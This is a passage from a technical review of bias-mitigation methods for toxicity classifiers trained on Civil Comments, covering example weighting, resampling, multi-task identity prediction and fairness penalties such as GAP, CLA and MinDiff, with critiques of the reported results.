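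The effect on decisions is very different. A comment that scores 0.30 under plain training scores 0.66 under weighted training if it belongs to the subgroup and 0.83 if it belongs to the background. A site that kept its threshold at 0.5 would flag background comments with as little as an 8% chance of being toxic, so it would have to choose a new threshold or recalibrate the scores.

In *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning*, Khan (2023) weighted training examples only by their toxicity label. When 8% of comments are toxic, balancing the two labels gives each toxic comment 11.5 times the weight of a non-toxic one. In theory, this multiplies every comment's predicted odds of being toxic by 11.5, whether or not it mentions an identity. The ranking of comments and all the AUC measures then stay the same, so such weights have no direct effect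 on identity bias.

Khan's BERT network had a BPSN AUC of 0.75 and a BNSP AUC of 0.97 for comments that mention black people, the usual pattern for a group whose harmless comments score too high. For Christians the values were 0.91 and 0.94. Khan compared this network only with a much simpler logistic regression, which had an overall AUC of 0.56, and not with an unweighted BERT network, so the results don't show that the weights helped. The reported overall bias score of 0.89 also doesn't match the published AUCs, which give about 0.87 with the competition formula.

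### The measured effect of weighting alone

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, compared the same network with and without identity-dependent weights. For a comment with label y and identity information z, their weight is

w = P(y) / P(y | z),

the share of all comments with that label divided by the share among comments with the same identity information. In the example with rates of 18% and 8%, taking 8% as the overall rate, a toxic subgroup comment gets a weight of 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 and a harmless one 0.92/0.82 = 1.12. The relative shift is again a factor of 2.5, but background scores stay where they were.

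Zhang and colleagues justify the formula by imagining an ideal set of comments in which toxicity does not depend on identity. They assume that the real data is a sample of this set skewed by prejudice, and that a comment's chance of selection depends only on its label and identity information. They also assume that each identity is mentioned as often in the ideal data as in the real data. Under these assumptions, w equals the ratio between a comment's probability in the ideal data and its probability in the real data. The weighted loss on real comments therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on ideal ones.

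The weak point is the assumption about selection. It requires, for example, that toxic comments about gay people have the same mix of wording in both sets and differ only in number. Even if that holds, a classifier trained for the ideal data will underestimate the toxicity of comments about gay people on a real site if users there attack them more often than other groups.

For Civil Comments, Zhang and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM and averaged ten runs. They calculated the weights from both identity labels and comment length, since short comments are more often toxic. They also trained the network with 15,249 extra comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, the kind of remedy Dixon and colleagues had proposed. They measured bias on template sentences built from 50 identity terms, using FPED and FNED, which sum the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

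| Training | Overall AUC | AUC on templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| Added text | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| Weights | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

Weighting removed about 97% of the false-positive gap but lowered overall AUC by 0.006, a statistically significant drop. Adding text removed 94% of the gap without measurably lowering AUC. Neither method changed FNED significantly.

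Weighting lowered the network's false-positive rate on the template sentences from 3.5% to 0.1%, and its false-negative rate from 6.8% to 6.1%. A uniform downward shift in the scores would have increased the number of missed insults, so weighting must have changed more than the scores' overall level. FPED fell partly because there were almost no false positives left, so the false-positive rate could differ little between identity terms.

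On two other data sets, weighting also reduced both gaps but again lowered overall AUC, from 0.960 to 0.956 on Jigsaw's 159,686 Wikipedia comments and from 0.920 to 0.897 on 12,097 tweets labelled for sexism. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop on the tweets to the removal of the bias. The ordinary test comments have the same link between identity and toxicity as the training data, so ignoring that link discards useful information.

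Zhang and colleagues did not report Subgroup, BPSN or BNSP AUC on real comments, so the benefit for real discussions is less certain.

### Winning methods in the 2019 Jigsaw contest

Jigsaw's contest rewarded gains in those three measures. Vasserman summarises the winners' methods as BERT models and "identity-aware data weighting". *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, yurayli's notes on an entry in the top 5%, describes a custom loss or weighted examples as necessary for reducing the bias but gives no figures.

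The third-placed team in *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* combined BERT, GPT-2 and several LSTMs, according to the code notes by sakami0000. One LSTM had two adjustable coefficients for its training weights, set to 0.1 and 1.0 by default, though it is unclear from the notes which comments they affected. For BERT and GPT-2, the default was to discard half of the non-toxic comments. This saves training time and, if the team chose the comments at random, should in theory double every comment's predicted odds of toxicity without changing the ranking.

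The published scores suggest that identity weights were not essential for a good result. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports 0.94295 for a small BERT network alone. Qishen Ha combined BERT, GPT-2 and a similar model, XLNet, in an entry submitted after the deadline. It scored 0.94656, which would have placed in the top ten. Morzhov's combination of six networks scored only 0.0006 lower than Ha's, and the paper describes no identity weighting. However, these two scores may come from different test comments.

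Neither Morzhov's paper nor either set of code notes compares the same network with and without identity weights. The contest therefore shows that successful teams used weighting, but not how much it contributed to their scores.

### Resampling and added text

Resampling changes how often training uses each comment. Tripling a comment's weight is equivalent to adding two more copies of it, so the same scores are best under both resampling and weighting, and the formula above applies to both.

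Weighting and resampling differ in practice because networks learn from small batches of comments. A large weight on a rare comment causes a sudden jump in the network's parameters whenever that comment appears in a batch, while resampling spreads the effect over several batches. Sampling common groups less often speeds up training but can leave out useful comments altogether, and repeating rare comments adds no new wording to the training data.

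In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, the Stanford researchers Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti tested a mixture of resampling and added text. They wrote template comments about different identities, used a network to paraphrase them and added the results to the training data. They then sampled 50,000 comments from each of the four groups. Their best network, a simple one that used word frequencies, gave these results on the original test data at a threshold of 0.5:

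| | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| False positives, identity comments | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| False positives, other comments | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| False negatives, identity comments | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| False negatives, other comments | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At this threshold, the rebalanced network was worse for people who write harmless identity comments, because it flagged almost four times as many of them as before. The difference between the false-positive rates for identity comments and other comments also grew, from 2 to 5 percentage points. The researchers nevertheless concluded that bias had fallen, because the ratio of the two rates fell from three to about two.

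The higher AUC probably doesn't reflect a better ranking either. An AUC of 0.76 is far too low for a network with such small error rates, unless the false negatives are reported as a share of all comments and the AUC was computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. In that case, the AUC is the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments not flagged. Rebalancing raises all scores, so more toxic comments score above 0.5, and this kind of AUC can rise even if the ranking stays the same.

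The researchers also changed the size of one group at a time. As they removed harmless identity comments, the gap between the false-positive rates for identity comments and other comments widened slightly. As they added toxic identity comments, the two rates converged until they were equal at 10,000 such comments, then diverged again. Both results fit the derivation, because each change raises the share of toxic comments in the subgroup, which raises the best score for an identity mention.

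Finally, the researchers tested the rebalanced network on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, and assumed that all were harmless. The network flagged 6.9% of them, while Perspective flagged 10.3%. The tweets it wrongly flagged included greetings for Ramadan and Israel's independence day. The researchers blamed a shortage of training comments about religion and sexuality, and noted that their paraphrases covered few positive contexts.

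### When a network cancels the weights

The derivation assumes that the network gives the same score to a mixture of toxic and harmless comments. A large enough network, trained for long enough, can instead memorise the label of every training comment. For each comment, p is then either 0 or 1, and the formula p/(p + c(1 − p)) returns the same value for any positive c. All the losses approach zero, so weighting them differently doesn't change the best solution.

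The weights can still affect which comments the network learns first, and therefore how it scores new ones, but the shift of ln c is not guaranteed. Resampling has the same limit, because extra copies of a memorised comment add nothing to the loss. Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss, has it too. Added text is different because the network has to fit comments it has not yet seen.

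yurayli recommends training on the share of annotators who found a comment toxic instead of a yes-or-no label. This doesn't avoid the problem. A network that has memorised the comments will reproduce each one's share exactly, however large its weight.

The third-placed contest team trained its BERT and GPT-2 networks for at most two passes through the data, and Khan trained for one, which took 23 hours. Networks trained this briefly are unlikely to have memorised most of the 1.8 million comments, so the example weights should still affect their scores.

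Overfitting is a greater risk for small groups. By Vaidya's count, only about 790 toxic comments in Civil Comments mention Jewish people. Weights inversely proportional to group size make each of these count hundreds of times as much as a harmless background comment. A large network could then memorise these comments early in training without learning to recognise other attacks on Jewish people. A developer can check for this by comparing the group's loss on training comments with its loss on held-out comments. If only the training loss keeps falling, a larger weight is unlikely to help.

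## Multi-task recurrent networks that also predict identity

An example weight works best when the network can detect which comments mention an identity. Training the same network to predict identities as well as toxicity is one way to improve this detection. The multi-task loss is a weighted sum of the toxicity loss and the losses of the other predictions. Vaidya and colleagues built a recurrent network of this kind for Civil Comments, and it gave better results for identity subgroups without lowering overall AUC.

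### The network

The network takes up to 220 words of a comment and represents each word by concatenating two pretrained embeddings. One comes from GloVe, which derives embeddings from how often words occur near each other, and the other from FastText, which learns them by predicting words from their neighbours. During training, the network drops a random 20% of the embedding values to avoid depending on a few of them.

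Two bidirectional LSTM layers, each with a hidden state of 256 numbers, then process the words. Attention produces a summary, and two dense layers of 512 units transform it. Every unit in a dense layer uses all the numbers from the previous layer.

The last dense layer produces a list of 512 numbers, h, from which the network computes ten scores. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), they are

toxicity = σ(w·h + b) and identity k = σ(wₖ·h + bₖ), for k = 1 to 9.

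The nine identities come from the Jigsaw contest. Only the weights w and the constants b differ between outputs, so all ten predictions depend on the same h. Vaidya and colleagues also tried giving each task its own dense layers, but shared layers worked better.

### The loss for one comment

If J is the cross-entropy of one output, the loss for a comment is

β·[α·J(toxicity) + (1 − α)·Σₖ J(identity k)].

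The task weight α is 0.6, the value that worked best on validation data. The example weight β is 3 for non-toxic comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others.

For example, the network might score a harmless comment that mentions gay people and no other group at 0.30 for toxicity, 0.90 for the "gay or lesbian" label and 0.02 for each of the other eight identities.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
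|---|---|---|
| Toxicity loss | −ln(0.70) | 0.357 |
| Identity losses | −ln(0.90) − 8·ln(0.98) | 0.267 |
| Combined with α = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 0.267 | 0.321 |
| Multiplied by β = 3 | 3 × 0.321 | 0.96 |

If the network had missed the mention and scored "gay or lesbian" at 0.10, the loss would have been 3.60, almost four times as high. Training therefore pushes the shared layers to encode which groups a comment mentions.

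The nine identity losses together outweigh the toxicity loss, with weights of 0.4 each, or 3.6 in total, compared with 0.6 for toxicity. The example weight multiplies the identity losses as well as the toxicity loss, so a harmless comment about gay people counts three times as much for learning to recognise both toxicity and the identity.

### Filling in the missing identity labels

Vaidya and colleagues trained a first network, with the same design but no attention, on the 405,130 comments with identity labels. They used its predictions as identity labels for the other 1.4 million comments, so about 78% of the identity labels in the final training data are predictions. They do not report how accurate these predictions are.

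If the first network fails to detect the identity group in a phrase such as "same-sex marriage", the final network is trained on comments containing that phrase as if it mentioned no group. The two networks have nearly the same design, so they are likely to fail on the same phrases. If the first network's guesses also determined which comments got a weight of 3, harmless comments with undetected phrases would not have received that weight.

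The first network probably also predicts too many identity mentions. Of the labelled comments, 47% mention at least one of the nine identities, partly because Jigsaw favoured comments likely to mention one when choosing which to label. Suppose the true share among the unlabelled comments is 10% and the wording is otherwise similar. A comment that the network gives a 50% probability of mentioning an identity would then have only about an 11% chance of mentioning one.

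According to *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2021), such errors can spread into the training meant to make a classifier fair. The paper's method keeps only confident guesses of group labels and assigns the other examples random groups, drawn according to how common each group is among examples with the same class label.

Predicting missing group labels can still work better than doing without them. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) did this for four image data sets and then trained with group DRO. With true group labels for as few as 1–33% of the images, it performed better on the worst group than methods that used no group labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) applies a similar method to Civil Comments, using "any identity" and "no identity" as the groups.

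### Results on Civil Comments

Vaidya and colleagues compared their network with ordinary recurrent networks using five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the data once. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that are flagged, both at a threshold of 0.5.

| Network | Overall AUC | Generalised mean AUC | Precision | Recall |
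|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.9694 | 0.9316 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 0.9696 | 0.9322 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Bidirectional GRU with attention | 0.9697 | 0.9325 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Multi-task, toxicity subtypes | 0.9693 | 0.9317 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Multi-task, identities | 0.9709 | 0.9407 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The multi-task model's overall AUC was 0.0012 higher than the best baseline's, but this difference was not marked as statistically significant. The gains in the other three columns were significant at the 5% level. The model's precision and recall imply that, across the whole data set, it would catch about 5,800 more toxic comments than the LSTM with attention and flag about 3,500 fewer harmless ones.

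Subgroup AUC rose by 3–5% and BPSN AUC by roughly 5–7% for comments that mention gay, black, Muslim or Jewish people. These gains are large, and the method was meant to raise BPSN AUC.

To show the practical value of the gain in generalised mean AUC, the paper states that 14.44% of the 191,671 comments mentioning an identity are non-toxic, which would be 27,677 comments. But according to the paper's own table, 14.44% is the toxic share and 85.56% are non-toxic, so there are about 164,000 non-toxic identity comments, about six times as many as stated. A gain in AUC also can't be converted into a number of false positives without the scores and a threshold.

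Vaidya and colleagues define the generalised mean as the power mean of the nine Subgroup AUCs, but its gain of 0.0082 is too small to fit that definition. If the four targeted identities had gained 3% each and the other five nothing, the power mean should have risen by at least 0.012. They may instead have reported the whole competition score, which also includes overall AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC.

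In that case, the published gains allow a rough estimate of the change in BNSP AUC, which the paper does not report. If only the four targeted identities improved, by 3% in Subgroup AUC and 5% in BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC hardly changed. If all nine improved by that much, BNSP AUC fell by about 0.04, which would mean that the model scored more attacks too low.

### The template test

Vaidya and colleagues also wrote seven harmless and seven toxic templates and filled each with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "muslim", "jew" and "black" in turn, making 84 sentences. Their network scored no harmless sentence above 0.40 and no toxic one below 0.80. Its scores for the harmless sentences averaged about 10% lower than the other models'. The ordinary convolutional and LSTM networks misclassified many sentences, especially those with "gay" or "black". Perspective misclassified none, though its scores for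 harmless sentences with "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" were higher than expected.

The high scores for toxic sentences are weak evidence that the network had not simply lowered every score, because most of the toxic templates are blunt, such as "I hate all ⟨identity⟩". An example weight of 3 lowers a score of 0.99 only to 0.97, so sentences like these would pass the test even after a general downward shift. Four of the seven harmless templates came from short comments in the data set, and the network may have seen some of those comments in training.

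### Which change produced the gain

Unlike the best baselines, the network with identity outputs predicts identities and gives harmless comments that mention identities a weight of 3. Separating the effects of these two differences requires four training runs, but the paper reports only two. The bidirectional LSTM with attention is the closest match without identity outputs.

| Generalised mean AUC | All weights 1 | Weight 3 for harmless identity comments |
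|---|---|---|
| Toxicity output only | 0.9322 | Not reported |
| Toxicity and identity outputs | Not reported | 0.9407 |

The network with toxicity subtypes has the same structure, but replaces the nine identity outputs with five for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Its generalised mean AUC was 0.9317, slightly below that of the ordinary LSTM with attention. It is unclear whether this network used the weight of 3. If it did, the weight did not improve this measure, and the identity outputs explain the identity network's gain. Otherwise, the result shows only that the five extra outputs don't help.

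Example weights alone could explain much of the rise in BPSN AUC and, judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, the lower scores on harmless templates. But if the weights had only lowered the scores of all comments that mention an identity by the same amount, Subgroup AUC would have stayed the same and recall would have fallen, whereas both rose. The identity outputs may have contributed to those gains, although weights can also affect what a network learns about the surrounding words. The paper therefore supports combining the two methods but does not show that predicting identity reduces bias by itself.

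### Why predicting identity might help

Vaidya and colleagues train a network to recognise identity words as well as toxicity. They expect this to reduce its reliance on identity words when predicting toxicity, because each output should learn to respond to different words. In "gay people are gross and universally hated", the toxicity output should respond to "gross and universally hated" and the identity output to "gay".

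The loss does not require this separation, because the identity losses do not depend on the toxicity score. With equal example weights, the best score for comments the network cannot tell apart is therefore still the share of them that is toxic, whatever the value of α. A network with enough data and capacity would end up with the same toxicity scores as under plain training.

The identity task can therefore help only by changing what a limited network learns from limited data. With human identity labels, the network can learn that "same-sex marriage" and "gay" refer to the same group, so it can apply what it learns about one term to the other. Better recognition of identities also helps the network lower the scores of the right comments when the example weights favor lower scores.

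Sharing layers can also do harm. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, point out that shared layers have to encode the features needed for every task, so the output for one task can rely on features meant for another. They prove this for a simple case with two yes-or-no labels, each with its own features. Unless the labels agree exactly half the time, the best classifier for either label also uses the other label's features. Toxicity and identity labels are correlated in Civil Comments, so training similarly encourages the toxicity output to use identity features.

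In Hu and colleagues' test on images containing two handwritten digits, the correlation between the labels changed after training. Adding the second task raised training accuracy from 98.1% to 98.7% but lowered accuracy on new images from 87.4% to 84.6%. Irrelevant features' share of the network's sensitivity rose from 26% to 33%. A random split of Civil Comments would not reveal this problem, because the link between identity and toxicity is the same in the training and test comments.

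The argument applies less strongly to toxicity classifiers, which receive the identity words as input whether or not they are trained to predict identity. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) found that networks encode information about race, gender and age even when trained for seemingly unrelated tasks. Adding the identity task makes this information easier to extract from the shared layers, but leaving the task out doesn't remove it.

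### Using the identity prediction to correct the score

Vaidya and colleagues' network does not use its identity scores to adjust the toxicity score. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, describe a way to do so. Their classifier predicts toxicity y and identity z together, with one probability for each of the four combinations. To remove the link between the two labels, it multiplies each probability by

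P(y)·P(z) / P(y, z)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. This factor equals P(y)/P(y | z), the example weight that Zhang and colleagues used, but here it applies to the output instead of the loss.

Suppose 18% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of all comments. If the classifier is sure that a comment mentions the identity and gives it a 0.30 chance of being toxic, the corrected score is

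(0.30 × 0.08/0.18) / (0.30 × 0.08/0.18 + 0.70 × 0.92/0.82) = 0.15.

Sun and colleagues trained on Civil Comments with a stronger correction, which treats all four combinations as equally common. The table shows the accuracy for each combination.

| Comments | Plain training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no minority identity | 92.2% | 84.5% |
| Non-toxic, minority identity | 90.4% | 79.3% |
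| Toxic, no minority identity | 68.6% | 83.0% |
| Toxic, minority identity | 68.3% | 84.2% |

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the lowest-scoring combination, rose from 68.2% to 79.3%. But the false-positive rate for harmless identity comments more than doubled, from 9.6% to 20.7%, and the gap between it and the rate for other harmless comments grew from 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points. Treating toxic and harmless comments as equally common raises all toxicity scores, so this version catches many more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

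Sun and colleagues also hid some of the human identity labels in the training data and replaced them with probabilities predicted by a first model. With 75% of the labels missing, close to the real share in Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy was 73.9%, about halfway between the results of plain training and of training with all the labels. With 94% missing, it was 66.6%, lower than with plain training.

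### Extra tasks that do not involve identity

The toxicity subtypes did not help, even though every comment has human labels for them. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that most subtypes have little to do with identity and that "identity attack" doesn't distinguish between groups. The subtypes also overlap heavily with toxicity, so they may give the network little new information. An "identity attack" output rewards the network for connecting identity words with abuse, the link the method is supposed to weaken.

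However, an extra task can help even without identity labels in training. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, trained BERT to classify Civil Comments while also predicting words hidden from the same comments. They added a penalty on large values in the last shared layer, which limits how much information that layer can carry. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.3% to 68.2%, close to group DRO's 69.9%. They still used identity labels on validation data to choose the best model.

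The penalty matters because a shared layer with enough capacity can serve both tasks separately and leave the toxicity output as biased as before. In a small artificial example, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the extra task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94% under a tight limit but lowered it from 48% to 0% under a loose one. Vaidya and colleagues' loss has no such penalty.

The benefit of the hidden-word task also depends on pretraining. On a 5% sample of Civil Comments, a BERT network trained from scratch reached a worst-group accuracy of 54.0% with plain training, 56.2% with the task, and 58.7% with more weight on misclassified comments. With pretrained BERT, the task did better than the weighting, at 69.4% against 68.0%. The recurrent network started with only pretrained word embeddings, so results from BERT may not carry over to it.

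### Identity tasks without example weights

Faal, Yu and Schmitt (2021), in *Domain Adaptation Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Mitigating Unintended Bias*, provide a cleaner test of the identity task because they used no example weights or filled-in labels. Their BERT network has one toxicity task and five identity tasks, for gender, religion, race, sexual orientation and disability. They trained the identity tasks only on comments that have identity labels. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the six task losses.

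They first adapted BERT to the style of the comments by training it to predict hidden words and whether two passages belonged together. They then trained it on the identity tasks alone for two passes through the data and on all six tasks for four more.

| Network | Generalised mean AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9499 | 0.853 | 0.729 |
| Adapted BERT | 0.9508 | 0.859 | 0.762 |
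| Adapted BERT with identity tasks | 0.9567 | 0.871 | 0.900 |

Adaptation accounts for 0.0009 of the gain in generalised mean AUC and the identity tasks for 0.0059. Compared with ordinary BERT, average BPSN AUC rose from 0.926 to 0.952 for sexual orientation and from 0.933 to 0.948 for race. Subgroup AUC rose less, from 0.924 to 0.930 for sexual orientation and from 0.924 to 0.935 for race, and did not change for disability.

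Faal and colleagues report neither overall AUC nor BNSP AUC. But ordinary BERT's generalised mean is higher than its average Subgroup AUC for every type of identity, so the generalised mean can't be a power mean of Subgroup AUCs and is probably the competition score. If so, the published averages imply a combined gain of about 0.004 for overall AUC and BNSP AUC. This rough estimate gives no sign that reducing false alarms led to more missed attacks.

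An error in the paper makes the BPSN results less certain. Its formula for BPSN AUC combines toxic subgroup comments with non-toxic background comments, which is the definition of BNSP AUC. The paper describes the metric correctly in words, so the mistake may be only in the formula. If the calculations followed the formula, the gains were in recognising attacks, not in avoiding false alarms.

Even with that doubt, the comparison with adapted BERT is better evidence for the identity task than the recurrent network's results, because it does not involve example weights. But it does not show how much a recurrent network would gain from the identity task alone.

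### Skipping labels that do not apply

Another kind of multi-task network predicts toxicity separately for each group. In *Same Same, But Different*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one output for all comments, one for comments about men and one for comments about women. In the usual set-up, "I hate men" is a toxic example for the men's output but a non-toxic example for the women's output, which therefore learns that hateful wording is harmless.

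Their conditional multi-task loss leaves out the labels that do not apply. If mₖ is 1 when a comment is about group k and 0 otherwise, the loss for that group's output is

Σₙ mₖ·J(toxicity for group k),

where the sum runs over the comments in a batch. "I hate men" then affects the shared layer and the men's output but not the women's output. The loss also gives toxic comments more weight because they are rarer.

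Gupta and colleagues trained on 48,588 Civil Comments about men, women or both. The table shows the share of toxic comments caught for each group.

| Network | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary multi-task | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Conditional multi-task | 28.7% | 31.2% |

The paper's confusion matrices, which break down correct and incorrect decisions, imply higher recall for the ordinary multi-task network, about 12% for men and 10% for women. The conditional loss still gives much higher recall. All the networks had an accuracy of about 86%, barely above the 85% they would get by calling every comment harmless.

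The conditional loss mainly reduced missed attacks, but it increased false alarms. Compared with separate networks, the false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 4.1% for comments about men and from 2.9% to 4.9% for comments about women. The gap in recall between the two groups grew from 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The method also requires a group label for every new comment, which a site would have to obtain from another classifier or from people. Gupta and colleagues do not report AUC, so the effect on the ranking of comments is unknown.

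Vaidya and colleagues' identity outputs do not have the problem that this loss corrects, because they predict whether a comment mentions a group, and "I hate men" is a correct negative example for "female". But the same loss could replace filling in labels if mₖ were set to 0 for every missing identity label, so that unlabelled comments trained only the toxicity output. Faal and colleagues' network is already trained this way. For the recurrent network, this would remove the first model's errors but leave only 405,130 comments for learning to recognise identities. Training it both ways, with the example weights unchanged, would show whether the 1.4 million guessed labels improve the results overall.

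## Loss terms that penalise gaps between groups

Example weights and extra tasks change the differences between groups only indirectly. A gap penalty makes such a difference part of the loss. The usual form is

total loss = L + λ·D,

where L is the average loss over all comments, D measures the difference between groups, and λ is a number that the developer chooses. With λ = 0, this is plain training. The training comments need group labels.

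Suppose that 90% of the comments belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that D is the squared difference between the two groups' average losses. Training could lead to either of two networks:

| | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | L | D | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.275 | 0.41 |
| Network 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.33 |

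Network 2 has a lower total loss than network 1 only when λ is above 1. Switching from network 1 to network 2 lowers group B's loss per comment by as much as it raises group A's, but group A has nine times as many comments, so the overall loss before the penalty rises.

The penalty acts like a group weight that changes during training. In this example, the effective weight of group B is 0.1 + 2λ(L_B − L_A), and that of group A is 0.9 − 2λ(L_B − L_A). For network 1, group B has a weight of 0.4 and group A 0.6 when λ = 0.5, but these become 1.3 and −0.3 when λ = 2. A negative weight means that training can lower the total loss by making the scores for group A worse. As the gap closes, the weights return to 0.1 and 0.9.

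### Group Accuracy Parity

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Fairly Accurate*, proposed a penalty of this squared kind, called Group Accuracy Parity (GAP). For several groups, the loss is

L + λ·Σ (Lᵢ − Lⱼ)²,

where Lᵢ is the cross-entropy for group i and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. Seven groups make 21 pairs. Within each group, the two labels carry equal total weight, because the aim is to equalise balanced accuracy: the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones.

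The task in this experiment was to detect which racial or ethnic groups a post targets, whether or not the post is toxic, rather than to classify toxicity. Gupta and colleagues used about 45,000 posts, half of which targeted black people and only 5% Pacific Islanders. They trained new layers on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with one output for each of the seven groups. The baseline used the same label weights but no gap penalty. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent and includes class-wise equal opportunity (CLA), an earlier penalty.

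| Target group | Baseline | CLA | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 86.9 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Latinx | 81.1 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Asian | 80.3 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| White | 75.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| Pacific Islander | 67.9 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| Native American | 65.0 | 73.9 | 79.0 |
| Average | 77.3 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Largest gap | 21.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |

GAP cut the largest accuracy gap between groups by 16.4 percentage points. About four fifths of that came from higher accuracy for the worst-served group. The rest came from lower accuracy for posts about black people, the largest group, which fell from 86.9% to 83.9%. Average precision rose from 71% to 79% and average recall from 58% to 68%. With CLA, average recall rose further, to 71%, but average precision fell to 54%. CLA equalises a different quantity, so a comparison by balanced accuracy favours GAP.

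These gains may not carry over to toxicity classification. The network had a separate output for each target group, so it could improve its detection of posts about Native Americans without changing the final weights for posts about black people. A toxicity classifier has one output for all groups, so a change that helps one group can more easily harm another. Gupta and colleagues did not compare GAP with weighting by group size or with group DRO.

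### Class-wise equal opportunity

GAP treats false positives and false negatives as interchangeable, which is a drawback for toxicity classification. Suppose that harmless comments about gay people have an average loss of 0.9 and toxic ones 0.1, while harmless comments about women have an average loss of 0.1 and toxic ones 0.9. If both labels count equally, each group has a loss of 0.5 and the GAP penalty is zero, even though the classifier flags harmless comments about gay people and misses toxic comments about women.

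CLA avoids this by comparing groups separately within each label. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, define the loss as

L + λ·Σ |L(y, a) − L(y)|,

where L(y, a) is the average loss for comments with label y in group a, L(y) is the average for all comments with label y, and the sum runs over both labels and all groups. If the two groups in the example are equally large, L(y) is 0.5 for both labels and the four differences add up to 1.6.

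Shen and colleagues show that, for two groups within the same label, the penalty adds λ to the weight of the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the weight of the other. Each group's original weight is its share of the training data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) count 17,784 toxic comments that mention an identity in a Civil Comments training set of 269,038, or 6.6%. These comments probably have a lower loss than other toxic comments, because identity words raise the score. If so, any λ above 0.066 gives them a negative weight, and training makes the classifier worse at recognising them as toxic until the two losses are equal.

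CLA's adjustment also stays the same size however small the gap is, so the weights can jump back and forth once the losses are nearly equal, whereas GAP's adjustment shrinks with the gap. This may be why CLA needed about 41 passes through the data in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, compared with 27 for GAP.

Shen and colleagues tested CLA on 100,000 tweets labelled happy or sad, using each tweet's dialect as a stand-in for the writer's ethnicity. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. The table shows the gap between the two dialects in the share of tweets classified correctly, combined over both labels.

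| Training | Overall F1 score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 40.2 |
| Weights by group size | 76.2 | 14.7 |
| CLA | 75.0 | 10.8 |

CLA narrowed the gap more than the weights did, but its overall performance was slightly lower. Both methods beat plain training overall because the test tweets were balanced, so dialect no longer predicted the label. In an ordinary Civil Comments test set, identity still predicts toxicity, so a similar overall gain is less likely.

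### MinDiff

MinDiff compares whole distributions of scores instead of average losses. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, apply it only to negative examples, which here means harmless comments, because their aim is to equalise false-positive rates. The penalty D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With s for the scores of harmless subgroup comments and b for those of harmless background comments, it is

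MMD = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2·mean k(s, b).

Each mean covers all pairs of scores of that kind. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²).

With l = 0.1, scores of 0.10 and 0.15 have a similarity of 0.78, while scores of 0.10 and 0.40 have a similarity of 0.0001. MMD is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores, and grows as scores become more similar to others in their own group than to those in the other group. Prost and colleagues found that values of l between 0.1 and 0.5 worked well, close to the standard deviation of the scores.

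If the two distributions matched exactly, the false-positive rates would be equal at every threshold and Negative AEG would be zero. BPSN AUC would then equal the AUC among background comments, and BNSP AUC would equal Subgroup AUC. But Subgroup AUC could still be low, because the penalty does not directly train the network to distinguish attacks on a group from harmless mentions of it.

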